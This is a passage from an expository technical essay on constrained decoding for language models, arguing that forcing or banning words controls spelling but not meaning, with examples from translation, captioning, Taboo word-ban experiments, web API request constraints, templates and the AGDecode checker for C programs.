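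To remedy this, the prompt stated the possible answers, and the decoder subtracted a penalty from the probability of all other tokens. A penalty of 1 bans a token, since no probability exceeds 1. Stating the answers was not enough by itself, and the penalty alone helped only partly. Together they brought Llama's score back up to 56.1% and Gemma's to just over 40%. Both scores are still below those with undisturbed prompts, so this is evidence that small models recovered from a formatting problem, not that they reasoned better.

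Combining instruction with enforcement can work better than either method alone, because the instruction makes acceptable texts probable and enforcement corrects the outputs that still break the constraint. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs contain a required name when the prompt doesn't mention it, and 98% do when the prompt does. Enforcement alone would have to change 95 of every 100 outputs, often by inserting the name where the model gives it a low probability. With the name in the prompt, enforcement has to change only two. The instruction also reduces the distortion from masking, because it makes acceptable texts more probable before any words are masked.

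Hauhio and Friberg's adapted input provides some evidence for this in ordinary text. When the Finnish word "hosa" must become "fire swatter", their program translates "fire swatter" back into Finnish, gets "paloswatteri" and puts that word in the source sentence. This makes the required term a more natural translation for the model. Adding this step to enforcement reduced the share of sentences with misused terms from 9.4% to 2.4% in one test and from 15.0% to 10.8% in the other. The learner stories provide no such evidence, because Kamzela and colleagues didn't combine their prompts with enforcement.

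The benefit depends on not changing outputs that already satisfy the constraint. With greedy decoding, a mask leaves such an output unchanged, but a constrained beam search can change it. The fallback suggested earlier for T5 avoids this by running the constrained search only when an output fails the check. If the same 1,000 requests in a million fail on every attempt, as in the last row of the retry table, the search would process those 1,000 and leave the other 999,000 texts unchanged.

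## Why controlling words does not control meaning

Good prompts and enforcement together can put the right words into a text with little loss of fluency, but they don't guarantee that the text is true. A word constraint applies to spelling, and sentences with opposite meanings often share almost all their words.

### The argument from strings to meaning

Suppose a program writes summaries of company records, and the records show that Acme bought Birch in 2025. To prevent errors, the operator requires every summary to contain "Acme", "bought", "Birch" and "2025". The argument that this doesn't make the summary true has four premises:

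1. The constraint automaton reads only the sequence of tokens. It has no access to the company records.
2. Some true texts and some false texts contain all the required words.
3. The language model's probabilities, together with the search method, determine which acceptable text the decoder returns.
4. The model sometimes gives a false text a higher probability than a true one.

It follows that a text can satisfy the constraint and still be false. The first premise holds by the definition of an automaton. For the second, three simple changes to a true sentence are enough:

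| Change | Text that the automaton accepts |
|---|---|
| None | Acme bought Birch in 2025. |
| Negation | Acme never bought Birch in 2025. |
| Swapped roles | Birch bought Acme in 2025. |
| Quotation | A forged letter said, "Acme bought Birch in 2025." |

All four texts leave the automaton in the same state, in which every required word has appeared. The last text may be true as a report about a letter, but the reader can no longer learn from it that the purchase took place. Enforcing the order of the words helps only a little. An automaton that requires "Acme", "bought" and "Birch" in that order rejects "Birch bought Acme", but it accepts "Acme was bought by Birch".

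The third premise follows from the target distribution for constrained sampling, which preserves the relative probabilities of acceptable texts. If the model gives the false sentence "Birch bought Acme in 2025" a probability of 0.03 and the true sentence 0.02, the false one is 1.5 times as probable before and after conditioning. Masking and beam search can favour one text over the other, but neither uses the company records to do so.

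The argument doesn't imply that constrained texts are usually false. A good model with the records in its prompt will usually describe the purchase correctly, but that accuracy comes from the model rather than the constraint. How often the fourth premise matters in practice depends on the model and the task.

### False sentences with the required words

Post and Vilar demonstrated the problem with a German sentence about someone who was reportedly a high-ranking member from Berlin. Without constraints, the system wrote "One should have been a high-ranking member from Berlin." They then chose English words by hand and forced them into the translation. The score is the log-probability divided by the number of words, so values closer to zero are better.

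| Required | Score | Change to the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.217 | None |
| is said to | −0.551 | "should" becomes "is said to" |
| Hamburg | −1.165 | "Berlin" becomes "Hamburg" |
| powerful | −1.360 | "should" becomes "is to", and "high-ranking" becomes "powerful" |
| weak | −1.431 | "should" becomes "weak point was to" |

When "Hamburg" was required, the search put it where a city name belongs. The result is as fluent as the unconstrained translation, so a reader who doesn't have the German source has no reason to doubt it. "Weak" has no counterpart in the source, so the search added a "weak point" to include the word. That error is easier to notice because the sentence makes little sense.

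The scores don't separate true translations from false ones. "Hamburg" scores better than "powerful", which is much closer to the meaning of the source. The unconstrained translation scores best, but it also gets the meaning wrong, turning hearsay ("is said to have been") into "should have been". An operator who rejected low-scoring translations would therefore keep some false ones and lose some good ones. These examples are hand-picked, so they show what can happen but not how often.

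Captions can be wrong even when the required word is a correct label. In one example from Anderson and colleagues, the label was "cricket", which in ImageNet means the insect. The search produced "A bird standing on top of a cricket field". WordNet, which supplied the label, has separate entries for the insect and the sport, but the constraint contained only the spelling they share.

Another failed caption had to include "racket", "tennis", "man" and "player". Without constraints, the model wrote "A man is playing a game of tennis". With them, it wrote "A man with a racket in front of a tennis player", which describes two people instead of one. The constraints can't specify that "man" and "player" refer to the same person.

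A text can also contain every required word and still leave out needed information. In the restaurant example from Chen and colleagues, the reply had every required name but not the number of seats. Adding "2" to the required strings wouldn't reliably fix this, because "We have 2 branches" would also satisfy the requirement.

Their constraints for DART have a similar gap, because they can require the subject and object of a fact but not the relation between them. If the fact is that Rihanna performed the album *Loud*, "Rihanna disliked Loud" satisfies the constraint and passes the test for missing strings. A zero error rate on that test therefore doesn't mean the relations are right.

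Models make such errors without constraints too. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 30% of summaries by the best systems of the time contained claims that the source didn't support. It illustrates the types of error with an article about vaccines. The article says that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014, and that a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready in the year the article was written.

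| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong action | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Wrong thing | An Ebola vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year. |
| Wrong circumstance | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Wrong order of events | Scientists tested the vaccine on people and then sequenced the virus's DNA. |

A decoder that required "FDA", "Ebola" and "2019" would accept the first sentence. Permitting only words from the article would exclude "rejected", but it wouldn't prevent the second and third errors, because every word in Li and colleagues' wording of them comes from the article.

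The model can also add a false claim to correct names. In another of their examples, the input was a table about Frank Lino, whose picture had the caption "FBI surveillance photo". The output gave his name, birth date and birthplace correctly, but it also called him a criminal defense attorney, although the table gave no occupation.

### Banned words and paraphrase

Banning words has the same weakness. Suppose an operator wants to keep alcohol out of a children's story and bans "wine". The model can still write "Merlot", "a drink made from old grapes" or "w1ne". The ban also rejects "There was no wine in the house", a sentence the operator may want. A permitted vocabulary would stop the misspelling, and probably "Merlot", but not a description made of common words.

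In July 2026, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested paraphrase directly with the party game Taboo. A player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on the card, and others try to guess it. The study used 194 Italian cards and two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, the second with and without written reasoning. An instruction to avoid the forbidden words and their relatives was one of the methods tested, and two others worked during decoding:

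- Blocked tokens: before decoding, the program blocks every token that shares a beginning with the stem of a forbidden word.
- Word check: the model writes freely until it completes a word. If the word is related to a forbidden one, the program goes back to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position and lets the model continue.

Each cell below gives the percentage of descriptions that contained a forbidden word or a related form, then the percentage that revealed the target word itself.

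| Model | No ban | Instruction | Blocked tokens | Word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.4, 1.5 | 7.2, 1.5 | 0, 1.5 | 0, 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.1, 12.9 | 24.7, 3.1 | 0, 17.5 | 0.5, 17.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 63.4, 4.1 | 1.5, 2.1 | 0, 7.7 | 1.5, 12.4 |

The bans removed almost all forbidden words, but gpt-oss-20b gave away the target word more often than it did without a ban. The target word was not on the forbidden list, and the prompt didn't tell the model to avoid it. An operator could add it to the list, but anyone who bans words to suppress a topic faces the same difficulty, because the model may use a revealing word that nobody thought to include.

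People guessed the target from 38.10% of the models' descriptions written under a decoding-time ban and 23.44% of those written under the instruction, so the ban didn't make the target harder to guess. Candussio and colleagues suggest that it pushed the models toward more precise paraphrases. But the evidence that the ban made guessing easier is weak. The percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Some correct guesses may also come from descriptions that contained the answer.

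The human players' results are better evidence that a writer can convey a meaning without the banned words. When people took time to write their descriptions, 97.5% of the descriptions contained no forbidden word or related form, and other people guessed 85% of the targets. A better writer than these two models can evidently convey most of the targets within the rules.

A ban can also fail when the model switches languages, because a list of Italian words doesn't cover their translations. About 6% of the descriptions written under a decoding-time ban switched out of Italian. The study didn't test misspellings.

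Wider bans catch more variants but also block harmless words. One card's target was "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, and its forbidden phrases included "per la miseria". Because that phrase contains "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words that began with the same letters. The word check avoids most of this overblocking because it compares complete words.

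Obeying a word ban also doesn't ensure that a description fits its target. With the ban enforced during decoding, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the forbidden concepts instead of the words. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word. They then steered Gemma away from those features as it wrote. Only 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules, and 45% of those shown to human guessers switched to another language. For this model at least, steering avoided the words much less reliably than blocking them did.

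### Real names and wrong choices

A closed list prevents the model from inventing names but not from choosing the wrong one. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues measured this difference in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (July 2026). A web API lets a program ask an online service to do something, such as add an event to a calendar. Each request needs an endpoint (a web address combined with a method such as "get" or "delete") and usually arguments, such as the event's date.

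Services publish specifications that list their endpoints and the arguments each one takes. Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that turns these specifications into regular expressions, which constrain the requests a model writes. Once the model has chosen a method, the constraint allows only addresses that support that method. After the address, it allows only that endpoint's arguments, and after an argument's name, only values of the right type. The model cannot end the request until it has supplied every required argument.

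The test had 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The models wrote either the whole request or only its arguments, with the correct endpoint already in place. These are the averages for open models:

| Share of requests (%) | Whole request, free | Whole request, constrained | Arguments only, free | Arguments only, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented an endpoint or argument | 31 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
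| Ran without an error | 92 | 81 | 98 | 85 |
| Did what the task asked | 13 | 28 | 26 | 57 |

(The first row counts endpoints for whole requests and arguments for the other test.)

The constraint removed every invented endpoint and argument, and it more than doubled the share of correct requests. The improvement for whole requests is even larger than it looks, because the 13% figure without the constraint leaves out models that produced no working code. Counting those models as zero would lower it to about 9%.

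But about 53% of constrained whole requests used only real endpoints and permitted arguments and still didn't do what the task asked (the share that ran minus the share that was correct). With the correct endpoint supplied, 28% still ran and did the wrong thing. This kind of error can be worse than an invented name, because a service will normally reject a request to an endpoint that doesn't exist but may carry out a valid request to delete the wrong event.

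The share of requests that ran also fell. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the constraint distorted the models' probabilities, as masking can do. Their regular expressions are also slightly too permissive because they don't always require opening and closing quotation marks to match.

Some rules never reach the constraint. The Google Calendar specification limits a page of results to 250 entries, but only in a written description, and the program that builds the constraint reads only the machine-readable part. The program also ignores some machine-readable limits, such as the permitted range of a number. When the model uses a variable as an argument, the constraint can check the variable's name but not its value.

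Adding the documentation of likely endpoints to the prompt helped the models choose, but not consistently. Without a constraint, it raised the average for whole requests from 13% to 22%. With both the documentation and the constraint, the best model reached 67%. But when the endpoint was already in place, the documentation led models to add valid arguments that the task didn't need, and combining it with the constraint did worse on average than using the constraint alone.

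### Writing the relation into the constraint

The operator could require the whole phrase "Acme bought Birch in 2025" instead of only the names. That would exclude both "Acme never bought Birch" and "Birch bought Acme", but not the forged letter, which quotes the phrase in full.

Requiring a longer phrase still can't control what the text asserts. The pattern $\Sigma^* c\,\Sigma^*$ accepts any text before and after the phrase *c*, so it accepts "It is not true that" followed by *c*. Banning "not" would still allow "It is false that" and "Nobody believes that", and would block harmless sentences such as "The price is not public".

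To exclude every denial, the operator has to control the text around the phrase as well. A template does this by fixing the whole message except for a few blanks:

> We have booked a table for [number] at [restaurant] in [city] on [date] at [time].

If the booking system fills in the blanks, the message is correct whenever the booking data is correct. It can't omit the number of seats, because the template has a blank for it. Templates can be written as automata, so a decoder can enforce them exactly. The survey by Li and colleagues describes template systems as usually reliable and faithful to their input, but less fluent and informative than neural models, because people have to write the rules.

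A service with ten kinds of message and five optional details could need 10 × 2⁵ = 320 templates, unless they can be assembled from smaller pieces. It would need more in languages where names take different endings. If the booking system fills in every blank, no words are left for the language model to generate, so an ordinary program could produce the same message.

A mixed design uses a fixed template for the sentence that states the facts and lets the model write the rest. This works well if the free part is harmless, but the model could still write "Please ignore the next sentence" before a confirmation. If the model also fills in the template's blanks, it can pick the wrong restaurant from a list of real ones. Templates therefore suit short, predictable messages, such as confirmations, much better than stories or translations.

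### When correct words improve accuracy

Another objection is that constraints often make texts more accurate. In the translation example, requiring "is said to" replaced a mistranslation with the exact reference translation. Using correct category labels as constraints doubled the share of captions that judges rated at least as good as human ones, and the web API constraint more than doubled the share of correct requests.

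Bayes' rule gives the condition for such an improvement. Let *T* stand for "the text is true" and *C* for "the text satisfies the constraint". For texts drawn from the target distribution,

$$P(T \mid C) = P(T)\cdot\frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(C)}.$$

A word constraint raises the share of true texts if true texts satisfy it more often than false ones do. Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 drafts are true, and a required name appears in 540 of the true drafts and 100 of the false ones. Keeping only the 640 drafts with the name raises the share of true drafts from 60% to 84%, but 100 of those kept are still false.

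If false drafts contain the name as often as true ones, requiring it doesn't change accuracy. This happens in the Acme example if the model always mentions both companies and its only errors are about which one bought the other. If the required word is wrong, as "Hamburg" was, no true text contains it and accuracy falls to zero.

A constraint helps most when it supplies information that the model lacked or failed to use. When Post and Vilar required random words from the reference translations, only about 18% of those words appeared in the system's unconstrained output, so most of them were new information.

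This reply refutes the claim that word constraints have nothing to do with truth, but it doesn't establish a guarantee, because a higher average doesn't make any single text certain to be true. The improvement also depends on someone choosing the right words.

### Checking meaning in programming languages

The first premise is weaker for programming languages. The definition of a language such as C specifies what each expression does, so a checker can work out some consequences of a program from its text. But the truth of an English sentence such as "We have booked your table" depends on the restaurant's records.

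Some systems already check types during decoding. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, October 2026) goes further with a system that checks C programs for three errors: using a null pointer (one that points to nothing), dividing by zero and reading a variable before it has a value. In one example, an unfinished function computes `16 / num`. The expression is grammatical and has the right types, but it fails if `num` is zero. AGDecode permits the division only if the earlier code ensures that `num` isn't zero.

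AGDecode builds on attribute grammars, which attach properties to each part of a program, such as the variables in scope and their possible values. It turns the rules for these properties into logical formulas, with placeholders for the unwritten parts of the program. For example, the rule for division requires that the result equal the first value divided by the second and that the second not be zero. A general-purpose solver then looks for a way to fill the placeholders that satisfies every formula. If none exists, the decoder blocks the token.

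In one test, the model began a function with "assert(arr)", which stops the program if the pointer "arr" is null. The solver later allowed the function to read from "arr". When Maghera and colleagues removed the assertion, the solver blocked the bracket that begins the same read. The solver's decision depends on a check several lines earlier, and a list of allowed words can't express that dependence.

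Maghera and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete if the solver always finds an answer, but in practice it often didn't. They ran CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks at three sampling settings, with a limit of five seconds per check, and between 21.7% and 25.4% of the checks timed out. After a timeout, the system can reject the token, which keeps the output safe but may block good programs, or accept it, as it did in the experiments. If it accepts the token, the program has a guarantee only if a later check approves the whole text up to that point.

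The system also could not backtrack when a later check failed. This was a particular problem for the C expression "*arr", which reads the value that "arr" points to. Once the model had written the asterisk, it had to name a pointer that was safe to read, and often there was none. Successful checks took a median of one to two seconds, far too slow to run at every token. Maghera and colleagues recommend checking at the end of each statement, when fewer continuations are possible and the formulas are simpler.

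They don't report how many of the finished programs solved their tasks. Their checks also don't fully model computer memory, so they can't rule out every memory error. Even perfect checks for the three errors wouldn't show that a program does what it is meant to do. For example, a function meant to add up a list of numbers would pass if it always returned zero, because it would use no pointers, do no division and read no variables.

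A programmer could in principle add a rule that the result must equal the sum of the list. The solver would then have to prove a harder property, and someone would have to state the rule correctly for every new task. Maghera and colleagues warn that writing comprehensive rules by hand is complex and error-prone.
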